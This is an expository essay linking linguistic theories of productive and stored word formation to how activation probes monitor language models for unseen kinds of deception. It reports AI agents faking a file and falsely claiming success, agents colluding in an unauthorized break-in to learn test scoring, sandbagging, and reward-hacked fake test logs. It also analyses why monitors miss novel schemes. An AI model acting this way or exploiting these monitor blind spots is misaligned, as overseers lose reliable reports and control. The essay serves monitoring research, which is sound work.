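# Productive and Stored Concept Combinations in Language Models, and the Monitoring of Unseen Concepts

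## Productive and stored combinations, and why monitors depend on the difference

English has several endings that turn an adjective into a noun. Speakers readily add -ness to new adjectives. Someone who has just learned "glitchy" can say "glitchiness" and be understood, even if neither speaker nor listener has met the word before. The ending -th also forms nouns, as in "warmth", "strength" and "width", but speakers almost never add it to other adjectives, such as "cool". Linguists call -ness productive and -th unproductive. On the classical account, speakers build words in -ness from their parts as needed and retrieve words in -th whole from memory. O'Donnell, in *Productivity and Reuse in Language*, describes language in general as having this kind of division of labour between a large inventory of stored items and a system that combines them into new expressions.

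The line between productive and stored combinations is less sharp than the textbook pair suggests. "Coolth" does occasionally appear; in *Corpus linguistics in morphology*, Baayen quotes an engineering text about a building in Harare that stores "night-time coolth" for the next day. Baayen considers "coolth" a possible but very improbable English word. Regular words also leave traces in memory, so Baayen treats the difference between combining and storing as a matter of degree that linguists can measure.

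The same distinction applies to the concepts inside a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text how to continue it. If a model deceives its user in a way nobody has seen before, it may represent the deception by combining features it already has (a false statement, a hidden failure, a user who cannot check), much as a speaker builds "glitchiness". Or it may have a separate representation for the whole scheme, as English speakers have "warmth". The difference matters to anyone who runs the model because monitors, the systems that flag dangerous behaviour, mostly learn from examples of known behaviour, and those examples may not include the case that matters most.

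### Activations, probes and false alarms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, or stage of its computation, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A toy model might compute (0.8, −0.3, 1.1) for the word "refund", while the list in a real model has thousands of numbers. A feature is a property that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. For example, if translating a sentence from English into French always shifts the activation in roughly the same direction, that direction is the feature for "French".

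A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. They might collect a thousand activations from honest answers and a thousand from deceptive ones, then fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe does it with a weighted sum,

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds the weights that the probe has learned and $b$ is a constant. With weights (1, −1, 0.5) and $b = 0$, the toy activation above scores 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.55 = 1.65. If the operator has set the threshold at 1, the probe flags it.

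Probes appeal to companies because they are cheap to run. A probe reuses numbers that the language model has already computed, whereas a text monitor needs a second language model to read everything that goes into and comes out of the first (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). Google has deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes are fragile when inputs differ from the training examples. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and a new kind of deception would be a bigger change than a longer prompt.

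Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Say a detector gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.5 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

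AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, but an operator has to choose one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags at a given threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector in the example catches all three deceptive answers but also flags one of the two honest ones, a false positive rate of 50%. At 0.6, it flags neither honest answer but misses one deceptive answer. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, operators need a very low false positive rate. Even at 1%, a million harmless conversations set off 10,000 alarms.

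A detector can have a high AUROC and still be of little use at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and shopping accounts) everyday jobs under pressure, and used another model to judge which of their reports misled the user. It then replayed the transcripts through an open model and trained linear probes on that model's activations. The probe for falsification (an explicit false claim) reached an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs (7 out of 37). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, even the 1% threshold would flag roughly one honest run in seven.

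### Three kinds of novelty

A deception can be new to a detector in three ways.

It can be a *new combination of known parts*, meaning that each part occurs in the detector's training data but the whole never does. One of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested had to forward an emailed return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. This case would be new to a detector trained on examples of forged files and, separately, false reports of success, but never on a forged file that supports a false report.

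Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports a much larger case from July 2026. Some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did so mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this new behaviour to largely familiar parts: cheating for a better score, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting one another's goals.

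The incident doesn't show whether a monitor that could recognise the parts would have detected the combination. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors of the models' written reasoning for these evaluations. When run afterwards, they flagged the activity very effectively, but by then the company had used what it learned from its investigation to improve their detection of exactly these behaviours.

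A deception can also be a *combination with an unknown part*. For example, a detector trained on lies in conversation might be applied to a model that is sandbagging, which means deliberately answering test questions badly so that its developers underrate it. The detector's training covered creating a false impression, but not creating one through bad work, without any of the false statements about the world that the detector has learned to recognize. Productive combination helps less here because a detector of the familiar part can respond to only some of what the model is doing.

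A *new stored unit acquired in training* changes the model itself. Suppose a company trains a coding model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and the scoring program accepts invented test logs. After many thousands of rewards for the same trick, the model might come to represent "invent a passing test log" as a single unit with its own direction. A probe fitted before this training would have no useful weight on that direction. A person reading the log would still call it a false claim about a test, and might not guess that the model's representation of it had changed.

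Researchers can hold a combination out of a detector's training data even when it appears in thousands of the model's own training documents, so the model may already have stored it. Only something invented for the experiment, such as a made-up word, is safely new to both the detector and the model.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A detector for the parts of a new concept should fire on the whole if the concept is productive, but may miss it if the concept is stored. For example, in a toy model with three numbers per activation, a false claim adds 1 to the first number, a forged file adds 1 to the second, and a probe for false claims has the weights (1, 0, 0). If the model represents the return-label trick as the sum of its parts, the activation is (1, 1, 0) and the probe scores it 1, the same as any other false claim. If the model has a stored unit for the trick, say (0, 0, 1), the probe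 scores it 0.

Either prediction could fail. Addition is only the simplest way to combine parts, and a model could compute the whole from its parts by a rule that leaves none of them detectable by a linear probe. Whether it does depends on the geometry of the model's internal code. A stored unit also may not be orthogonal to everything the detector has learned.

A concept can also be partly productive and partly stored. In the toy model, such a concept might be (0.5, 0.5, 0.7), where the parts are present but weaker and the whole adds a component of its own. The probe for false claims then scores 0.5, and whether it raises an alarm depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate.

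Ordinary English phrases show a similar effect. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, trained classifiers to recognize the word "up" in a model's activations, using 1,000 sentences in which it was a plain preposition. They then applied the classifiers to phrases such as "pick up". In all four text models, "up" scored lower in more frequent phrases. The score also fell when the verb made "up" easy to predict. The model's representation of a familiar phrase therefore still contains "up", but in a less recognizable form.

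Houghton and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store frequent phrases whole. But "up" also means something different in "give up" than in "up the hill", and that change of meaning would lower the score too. To test this explanation, they trained new classifiers that also had to detect the letters "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". The effect of frequency held in all four models, while the effect of predictability disappeared in one and reversed in another. This weakens the explanation based on meaning but doesn't rule it out, because about half of the positive examples were still the preposition.

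Deception is very different from a phrase like "pick up". But if dangerous concepts behave the same way, a detector that looks for a concept's parts would catch a newly improvised scheme more easily than one the model had encountered, or carried out, many times in training.

### What the model represents and what the detector reads

A detector can fail on a new deception because the familiar parts are absent from the activation, or because it never learned to read those parts and relied on something else that occurred with them in its training data. A missed detection therefore doesn't prove that the model stores the concept separately, since the cause may be what the detector learned rather than how the model represents the concept.

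Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, distinguished these cases in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A linear probe trained on deception in role-play reached an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging, not much better than guessing. A probe trained on sandbagging itself reached 0.869, even though they restricted it to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Those directions therefore contained the information needed to detect sandbagging, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction.

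These two numbers are equally consistent with storage, because if the model had a separate unit for sandbagging, the role-play probe would still fail and a probe trained on sandbagging would still succeed. But a further experiment is evidence against storage. Yoo and Skapars selected some of the 100 directions, about 14 on average, and fitted a probe on them using only role-play examples. It scored about 0.83 on sandbagging. Some of what marks deception in role-play therefore also marks sandbagging, but cues specific to role-play obscured it in the original probe. However, choosing the directions required labelled examples of sandbagging, and nobody has such examples for a truly new kind of deception.

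We can sometimes guess what a probe has learned to detect. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes scored a perfect 1.000 on data like their training set, but the best score across two unseen datasets combined was 0.722. Nearly all of the drop came from one dataset, where the deception was in the answer itself and no probe scored above 0.706. In the other, as in the training data, honest and deceptive cases contained identical answers and differed only in the preceding instructions, and four of the five probes stayed above 0.95. The probes had probably learned to recognize a setting that calls for lying rather than lying itself, so their failure is little evidence about whether the model builds its concept of lying or stores it.

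A detector's success on a new combination also calls for caution, because the detector may have responded to something that only resembles one of the combination's parts. *Joint Semantic Synthesis and Morphological Analysis of the Derived Word* (2017) points out that "hearth" should not be analysed as "hear" plus "th", even though it ends in -th. Similarly, a probe that responds to the vocabulary of fraud would fire on many new frauds, but also on honest articles about fraud. Even a probe that finds the right information shows only that the information is available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that the rest of the network never uses.

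A more powerful probe may learn to work out the answer itself when the model's representation does not supply it, so using one is not a simple remedy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether information is present in an activation, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a probe must be to do so. Researchers like linear probes partly because they are too simple to compute much themselves. But when a linear probe fails to detect part of a combination, that part may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

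## What decides between combining and storing in human language

Linguists have argued for decades about why English speakers build "glitchiness" when they need it but retrieve "warmth" whole from memory. Some of their answers are equations or computer models, so researchers can test whether a neural network behaves the same way.

### Four accounts of what speakers store

O'Donnell turned four accounts into probabilistic models that differ in what they store in memory. For example, "agreeability" consists of "agree", "-able" and "-ity". Under *full parsing*, a speaker stores only the smallest parts and assembles the word from them every time. Under *full listing*, the speaker assembles the word once, then stores and reuses it, but still has to build "countability" from the smallest parts. An *exemplar* model stores the whole word, its smallest parts and every fragment in between, such as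 "-ability" with an open slot for a verb. *Fragment Grammars*, O'Donnell's own proposal, can also store fragments of any size, but infers from the data which ones are worth storing. A learner who hears "-ability" on many different verbs would store the ending with its open slot, and one who keeps hearing "warmth" would store the whole word.

A fragment is worth storing if it helps to predict the words to come. Since probabilities sum to 1, any probability a learner reserves for new words is taken from familiar ones. Suppose a learner has heard a hundred nouns in -th, all of them "warmth", "strength" or one of a few others. Reserving half the probability for new -th nouns would halve the probability of each familiar one. If the next hundred are also familiar, the learner will have given that sequence a probability $2^{100}$ times lower than if it had reserved nothing. But it would be a mistake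 to reserve nothing for new -ness nouns, because the first "glitchiness" would then have a probability of zero.

O'Donnell's trade-off is therefore between predicting novelty and predicting reuse. *Fragment Grammars* (O'Donnell, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2009) still used an older version, in which storing more means computing less. The difference matters for a machine with memory to spare. It could ignore how much memory storage takes, but its probabilities would still have to sum to one, so giving more probability to reuse would leave less for novelty.

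Full listing and Fragment Grammars use the same formula to choose between reusing something and building it afresh. If the model has produced $N$ items so far, built $K$ of them afresh and used item $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, then

$$P(\text{reuse } i) = \frac{n_i - a}{N + b}, \qquad P(\text{build}) = \frac{aK + b}{N + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Let $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, and keep a separate tally for each ending (a simplification, since the real models keep one for each word class). If a hundred -th nouns came from only 5 different words, the chance of building a new one is 3.5/101, or about 3%. If a hundred -ness nouns came from 60 different words, it is 31/101, or about 31%. And if "strength" accounted for 40 of the -th nouns, the model reuses it with a probability of 39.5/101, or 39%. Repetition makes a whole more likely to be the next thing retrieved, while variety makes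 it more likely that the next thing is new.

### Baayen's P and the test on English suffixes

To test the models, O'Donnell needed a separate measure of how productive each suffix is. Baayen supplies one, called P, which relies on words that occur exactly once in a collection of texts:

$$P = \frac{\text{number of words with the affix that occur once}}{\text{all occurrences of words with the affix}}.$$

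Bauer, Beliaeva and Tarasova, in *Recalibrating Productivity*, imagine a small collection of words containing "bachelordom", "Christendom", "earldom", "fairydom" and "martyrdom" once each, "officialdom" twice, and "kingdom" three times, once in the plural. The collection has seven types (distinct words) and ten tokens (occurrences). Five of the words occur only once, so P is 5/10, or 0.5.

Real values are far lower, because familiar words keep recurring as the collection grows. In 42 million words of Dutch, Baayen found a P of 0.031 for -ster, which forms nouns for women who do something, and 0.001 for the verb prefix ver-. Yet ver- appeared in more different words (985 against 370) and in more words that occurred only once (274 against 161). Its P is lower because verbs with ver- are used so often that the ones occurring once make up a tiny share of all its uses. P matches what speakers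 do here. When Baayen gave people five minutes to list words with a particular affix, they invented many more with -ster than with ver-.

Counting the words that occur once helps estimate how likely new words are, even though most of the words counted are not new. Pierrehumbert and Granell, in *On Hapax Legomena and Morphological Productivity*, point to a connection with Good-Turing smoothing, a statistical method for giving some probability to events that have not happened yet. The method uses the share of observations that have occurred only once so far to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. P therefore estimates how much of an ending's total probability should go to words nobody has heard.

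O'Donnell trained the models on over 25,000 word types (7.2 million tokens) containing 338 suffixes, and computed the probability that each suffix's next use would be a new word. The table shows how these probabilities correlate with P and with P*, another of Baayen's measures, which is the share of a collection's once-occurring words that carry a given affix.

| Account | What memory holds | Correlation with P | Correlation with P* |
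|---|---|---|---|
| Full parsing | The smallest parts | 0.000 | 0.480 |
| Full listing | Every whole already built | 0.692 | 0.568 |
| Exemplar (two versions) | Every fragment | 0.346 and 0.143 | 0.402 and 0.500 |
| Fragment Grammars | Fragments chosen by inference | 0.907 | 0.662 |

Full parsing fails on P because it tracks how often -th occurs, but not that -th keeps occurring with the same few adjectives. The model's 0.907 agreement with P is impressive, but it doesn't establish what happens in speakers' minds. O'Donnell points out that no gold standard for productivity exists, and some agreement was likely because P and the model both depend on the same pattern of rare and common words. The model's lead is also much smaller on P*.

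A second test, on the English past tense, doesn't depend on Baayen's measures. O'Donnell checked whether each model correctly inflected regular, irregular and invented verbs. Full listing did well on verbs it had encountered but less well on new ones. One of the exemplar models did well on the regular and invented verbs but never learned the irregular ones. Fragment Grammars did best across the three groups combined.

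### The Tolerance Principle

The linguist Charles Yang offers a much simpler criterion, with a sharp cut-off. According to Yang (2018), in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, a learner adopts a rule that could apply to $N$ types if the number of exceptions, $e$, satisfies

$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N},$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. If there are more exceptions than that, the learner memorizes every item and doesn't generalize at all. With 10 types the limit is 10/2.30 = 4.3, so the learner can accept 4 exceptions. With 100 types it is 100/4.61 = 21.7, which allows 21 (Yang's own table rounds it to 22). The tolerable share falls from 40% to about 21%, and with 1,000 types it is under 15%. Small vocabularies thus make rules easier to learn.

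The formula comes from the time it takes to find a word. Suppose that a speaker searches a mental list in order of frequency, one word per step. By Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The word at rank $i$ then has the probability $1/(iH_N)$, where $H_N = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$, and a search takes on average

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} i \cdot \frac{1}{iH_N} = \frac{N}{H_N} \approx \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

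steps. A speaker who has a rule must first check that the word is not an exception, so a regular word takes about $e$ steps. The rule therefore saves time only if $e$ stays below roughly $N/\ln N$.

English verbs satisfy the condition. In a five-million-word sample of speech to children, Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. The limit for 1,022 verbs is 147 exceptions, so children should adopt -ed as a rule, and they do.

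The principle also implies that a learner can gain a rule and later lose it. Children sometimes say "I said them no", following the pattern of "I gave them milk". Of the 40 most frequent verbs of this kind in Yang's list, 30 allow the construction and 10 don't, which is just within the limit of 10.8. Among the top 50, 16 don't, which exceeds the limit of 12.8. A child whose vocabulary grows past that point should stop generalizing and memorize which verbs allow the construction, or look for a narrower rule.

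### Is productivity graded or all-or-nothing?

Yang holds that a rule is either productive or not, while Baayen treats productivity as a matter of degree. The best evidence for a sharp boundary comes from infants. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) reviews experiments in which 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences, some of which followed a word-order rule. Yang's limit for 16 items is 5.77 exceptions. Infants generalized the rule when 11 sentences followed it and 5 did not, but failed to when the split was 10 to 6. They did about as well with 11 as with all 16, which suggests the change is abrupt rather than gradual. But age seems to matter, because in another of the experiments, children aged five to seven also showed all-or-nothing learning, whereas adults reproduced the frequencies they had heard.

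The linguist Hans-Olav Enger objected in 2022 that the principle wrongly rules out the spread of minority patterns, citing Norwegian dialects among other examples. Yang (2023), in *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, replied that the principle does not rule this out, because a learner who finds no general rule divides the words into groups and tries again. Say 50 words follow three patterns, with 20, 20 and 10 words each. The limit is 12 exceptions, so no pattern can be the rule for all 50. But if the first 20 words share one feature and the next 20 share another, each group can have its own rule, and the 10-word pattern becomes the rule for the rest. Yang explains the German plural ending -s this way. It applies to fewer nouns than any other German plural ending, yet speakers extend it to new words such as "iPhone".

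This answers the objection in principle, but the prediction now depends on how the learner divides the words. Yang restricts the choice by preferring divisions that leave fewer exceptions, and has worked with colleagues on a program that searches for them. It remains unclear whether Enger's dialect examples are real exceptions. Yang complains that Enger never calculated the limit for any of them, but Yang did not calculate it either, because usable data were lacking.

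Yang also cites evidence that children wrongly make irregular verbs regular ("goed") 8–10% of the time, but make regular verbs irregular only 0.2% of the time. But resemblance to familiar verbs affects how people inflect both regular and irregular verbs, so Baayen argues that both kinds rely on analogy with stored examples and differ only in degree.

A recent experiment with adults fits neither Yang's formula nor Baayen's P. Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025), in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, taught 100 adults invented nouns with two plural endings, such as "hargmo" and "puthni". One group heard each ending equally often, but one ending appeared on eight nouns and the other on four. With 12 nouns the limit is 4.8 exceptions, so by Yang's formula the first ending should be fully productive and the second not at all. P is zero for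 both, since no noun occurred only once. People used the endings on new nouns roughly in proportion to how often they had heard each, with a slight preference for the ending they had heard on a larger number of low-frequency nouns. The same preference appeared in a second group, where both endings had four nouns but one had a more uneven spread of common and rare ones. Pankratz and colleagues conclude that people extend the rule they have encountered with a larger number of rare words.

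Part of the disagreement may come from treating two questions as one. Bauer and colleagues distinguish availability (whether speakers can use a process at all) from profitability (how much they use it). Availability could be all-or-nothing even though profitability varies by degree. They also show that a single figure for an ending can mislead. In a large collection of American English, they found over 1,000 words in -ality and 91 in -alness, but 154 in -fulness and none in -fulity. Speakers add -ness freely to some kinds of adjective and rarely to others, and a concept inside a language model could likewise combine freely with some kinds of concept and rarely with others.

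O'Donnell's Fragment Grammars reproduced both the sharp contrast between regular and irregular verbs and the gradual scale from -ness to -th, so a single method of inference can produce either pattern, depending on the data.

### Productivity without rules or stored parts

All these accounts assume that speakers have something like a stored -ness. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (Baayen, Berg and Mohamed, 2025) describes a model without one, the discriminative lexicon. The model represents a word's form by the short letter sequences in it ("airfield" contains "air", "irf", "rfi" and so on) and its meaning by a vector that summarizes how people use the word in text. It then learns a mapping from forms to meanings, using data that doesn't mark where a stem stops and an ending begins. In the simplest version, each letter sequence has its own vector,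 and the model adds these vectors to predict the word's meaning.

Such a model can still be productive, meaning that it can find the meaning of words absent from its training. Baayen and colleagues propose using its accuracy on those words as a graded measure of productivity. Models of this kind found the right meaning for 64.3% of held-out Finnish noun forms, but only 28.9% of held-out Malay words with prefixes and 12.6% of held-out English compounds. The Finnish model took word frequency into account in training, but the other two did not. Models that did scored 14.6% on the Malay words and zero on the English compounds.

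The model does well on Finnish because each ending changes the meaning of many nouns in a similar way. During training, the vectors for word-final letter sequences came to resemble the average meaning of nouns in the corresponding grammatical case. The model therefore learned something that works like an ending, although it has no separate entry for it.

Compounds are closer to the monitor's problem. Both words in every held-out compound had appeared in the model's training, yet the model rarely found the compound's exact meaning. For "airfield", it relied heavily on the letter sequences where the two words join, "irf" and "rfi". But "rfi" also occurs in "butterfingers" and "starfish", so it is little help in working out the meaning of a new compound. Using whole words instead helps only a little. In another data set, adding the meaning vectors of the two words identified 18.0% of held-out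 compounds, and a fitted linear rule raised this to 23.8%. People also struggle to guess what a new compound such as "acid cap" means.

The model often came close to the right meaning, which was among the ten nearest candidates for 69% of the held-out compounds. Its errors are therefore less of a problem for a monitor than they seem, because a detector that looks for one part of a concept, such as a false claim, doesn't need to recover the exact meaning of the whole.

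### Two predictions, and why a neural network may not follow them

The first prediction is that speakers tend to store frequent wholes. Baayen's version compares the frequency of the whole with that of its base. "Swiftly" is more common than "swift", whereas "softly" is much rarer than "soft", and speakers drop the "t" more often in "swiftly" than in "softly", as if "swiftly" were no longer "swift" plus an ending. Across 80 English word-formation patterns, relative frequency accounts for 41% of the variation in P (on a logarithmic scale).

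The second is that parts that occur in many different wholes become productive. High frequency alone is not enough. In one of Baayen's counts, 146 irregular English verbs occurred 2.5 times as often as 1,454 regular ones, yet speakers add -ed to new verbs and almost never apply the irregular patterns to them. The intuition, as Perek and Goldberg explain in *The productivity of constructions*, is that someone who has met a pattern with many different words has more reason to expect it with another.

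If both predictions hold for a language model, a trick that it has repeated thousands of times in training, such as inventing a passing test log, should tend to acquire its own representation. False claims about refunds, test results, dates and many other things should give it a reusable feature for false claims, which a detector could then find in a new scheme. (The variety of a detector's own training data is a separate matter.)

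Neither prediction necessarily holds for a neural network. Yang's formula assumes that people search through exceptions one at a time. Critics doubt that the brain works this way, since it does many things in parallel, and Yang answers that people behave serially in many tasks. A transformer, the usual design for language models, performs the same number of steps on a token however many exceptions it has learned, so a shorter list would save it no time.

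O'Donnell's trade-off applies better to language models, since they also have to divide a fixed amount of probability among possible next tokens. But this constrains a model's predictions, not its activations. A network could predict "glitchiness" and "warmth" equally well using separate parts, stored wholes or both, and the discriminative lexicon shows that a system can handle new words without separate entries for their parts. A probe reads activations, so it may not find a concept's parts even when the model uses the concept productively.

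Friedman and colleagues tested the Tolerance Principle directly on BabyBERTa, a small transformer, which they trained from scratch many times. Each training sentence contained three made-up words followed by the same three in another order. Most sentences used one order for the repeated words, and the rest, the exceptions, used a second. The researchers tested with new words whether the model preferred the main order to a third one it had never seen. Accuracy often stayed high with more exceptions than Yang's formula allows, and it showed no significant jump at that limit in six statistical tests. The preference test was lenient, though, because a model could pass it while treating the exceptions as just as normal as the main order.

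Repetition also mattered, contrary to the principle, which counts only distinct items. After four passes through the data, the model learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, even without exceptions. After ten passes, it learned something from 2,000, whereas the infants had needed only 16. A small model trained on artificial sentences can't show what a large one does with the concept of deception, and Friedman and colleagues measured the model's preferences, not its activations. But their results justify testing both predictions on language models, for instance with invented words, before relying on either.

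## Which internal codes let a detector recognize unseen combinations

A probe can find a familiar part in a new combination only if the network encodes that part much as it did in the probe's training examples. Coloured shapes give a simple example of when this happens. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows them from Thorpe, who used them in 1989 to compare ways neurons might represent objects.

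### Three codes for coloured shapes

Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. A *local* code has sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A *compositional* code has eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square turns on two of them. A *dense* code needs only four, because four neurons have sixteen possible on-off patterns, one for each coloured shape.

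A linear probe can read "red" from the local code without error by giving a weight of 1 to the four neurons for red shapes and 0 to the rest. But the code's features are for red circles, red squares and so on, so, as Olah points out, it would be odd to conclude that it has a feature for red.

The difference matters when a combination is missing from the probe's training data. If the probe trains on red circles, triangles and stars but no red squares, the red-square neuron is never on. Training then gives that neuron no weight, and the probe scores a red square 0. In the compositional code, the same training puts the weight on the neuron for red, which is also on for a red square. A linear probe usually can't read colour from the dense code, even for the shapes it trained on.

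Trained networks can behave like the local code. *Beyond Decodability* found that image models trained from scratch often had features a linear probe could decode but lacked the additive structure needed to handle new combinations. That structure appeared only when the training data was very diverse, which fits the linguists' observation that patterns become productive when speakers meet them in many different words.

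One advantage of the local code is that a weighted sum can select any set of coloured shapes from it, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. No weighted sum can do this in the compositional code, because the scores of the two wanted shapes add up to the same total as those of the two unwanted ones. Each total counts black, white, circle and triangle once.

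Compositional codes also take up a lot of space. Ten on-off neurons have $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern, so ten neurons can represent only ten features. If no two features ever occur together, the same neurons can represent about a thousand, although reading them back takes more than a weighted sum. Representing more features than there are neurons, or dimensions, is called superposition. Olah therefore sees composition and superposition as competing ways to use the same space.

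A network can mix the two if most combinations never occur, because it can then use the spare patterns for other features. In one of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape. A language model probably needs such a mixture, because it has to represent far more concepts than its few thousand dimensions, and only a few of those concepts are relevant to any one word.

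### How a partly stored concept weakens a probe

A concept can lie anywhere between the local and the compositional code. Let $f$ be 1 for a statement that the speaker knows to be false and 0 for an honest one, and let $s$ be the setting, such as customer service or software testing. Suppose the activation is

$$z = a\,(f u + v_s) + (1-a)\,w_{f,s}.$$

Here $u$ is a reusable direction for known falsehoods, $v_s$ is a direction for the setting, and $w_{f,s}$ is a separate direction for each combination of the two. All these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, so a probe along one scores the others 0. The number $a$ measures how productive the code is. At $a = 1$ the code is purely additive, and at $a = 0$ every combination is a stored unit.

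A simple way to build a probe is to take the average activation of falsehoods in one setting and subtract the average activation of honest statements there. This gives the weights

$$d = a\,u + (1-a)(w_{1,s} - w_{0,s}).$$

In the training setting, the probe scores falsehoods higher than honest statements by $a^2 + 2(1-a)^2$. A new setting has different stored directions, which are orthogonal to the part of $d$ that came from the old ones, so the gap shrinks to $a^2$.

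Without noise, any gap above zero would be enough to rank every falsehood above every honest statement. Real activations also vary for unrelated reasons, so the last two columns of the table assume Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction.

| $a$ | Gap in training setting | Gap in new setting | Ratio | AUROC in training setting | AUROC in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
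| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An operator can learn almost nothing about $a$ from results in the training setting. All four probes perform very well there, and the one that will fail completely in the new setting performs best. At a low false-alarm rate, detection also drops more between settings than the AUROC suggests. With $a = 0.5$ and a threshold that flags 1% of honest statements in each setting, the probe catches 71% of falsehoods in the training setting and 9% in the new one.

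Training on more settings helps only if the code is at least partly productive ($a > 0$). When the probe averages over $S$ settings, the reusable part stays at full strength while each stored part shrinks, and the gap in the training settings becomes $a^2 + 2(1-a)^2/S$. With $a = 0.5$, going from one setting to ten raises the ratio from 1/3 to 5/6 and the AUROC in a new setting from 0.75 to 0.86.

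The assumption that all stored directions are orthogonal is pessimistic. If the stored direction for lying about a refund is similar to the one for lying about a delivery date, a probe for the first will partly detect the second.

### What guaranteed transfer requires

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, approached the question from the other end. They assumed that probes always recognize new combinations and worked out what the code must then look like. Their definition of success has three requirements:

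- *Divisibility*: for every combination of concepts, some region of the activation space is one that the probes assign to that combination.
- *Transferability*: probes trained on any permitted training set classify all combinations correctly, including those they never saw.
- *Stability*: probes trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers $k$ concepts, each either present or absent, and linear probes trained in the standard way (gradient descent on a logistic loss). It holds for two rules about which training sets are permitted. The first permits every set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, which is just over half of the $2^k$ possible. The second permits every set made up of one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts there are 1,024 combinations, and a training set contains 513 of them under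 the first rule and 11 under the second.

If all three requirements hold, the activation for a combination $c$ must be a sum with one vector per concept,

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i},$$

and the change $u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}$ that adds concept $i$ must be orthogonal to the change that adds any other concept.

An example with two concepts shows why. Let the activation be (0, 0) for an ordinary case, (1, 0) for a false claim and (0, 1) for a forged file. We want to find where the combination of a false claim and a forged file has to be. A probe may train on any three of these four cases, and training places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. A forged-file probe trained on every case except the combination has its boundary where the second coordinate is 0.5. If it instead trains on the ordinary case, the false claim and the combination, its boundary lies halfway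 between the false claim and the combination.

If the combination is at (1, 3), the second boundary is at height 1.5, so the probe misses a forged file on its own, which is at height 1. If the combination is at (1, 1.2), the second boundary is at 0.6. Every probe now classifies all four cases correctly, but its probabilities depend on which three cases it was trained on, so the code still violates stability. The probabilities are the same for every training set only if the combination is at (1, 1), the sum of the parts.

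The general proof uses the smaller training sets, where one example is the only one with its value of concept $i$. That example must lie exactly on the margin, the line through the examples closest to the boundary. Every combination is this single example in some permitted set, and stability makes the probe the same for all sets, so every combination lies on the margin. Each combination's score for concept $i$ is therefore exactly +1 or −1, whatever other concepts are present.

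The probe's weights $w_i$ also point along the shortest line from the odd one out to the region spanned by the other examples. Uselis and colleagues show that this line always ends at the example that differs only in concept $i$. Adding concept $i$ therefore shifts the activation by the same vector, $2w_i/\lVert w_i\rVert^2$, in every combination, which makes the code additive. This shift can't change the score for any other concept, so the shifts for different concepts are orthogonal. Conversely, an additive code with orthogonal shifts meets all three requirements.

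A related result is that the space needs at least $k$ dimensions for linear probes to read $k$ concepts in every combination. This is a rigorous counterpart of Olah's count of ten composable features in ten neurons.

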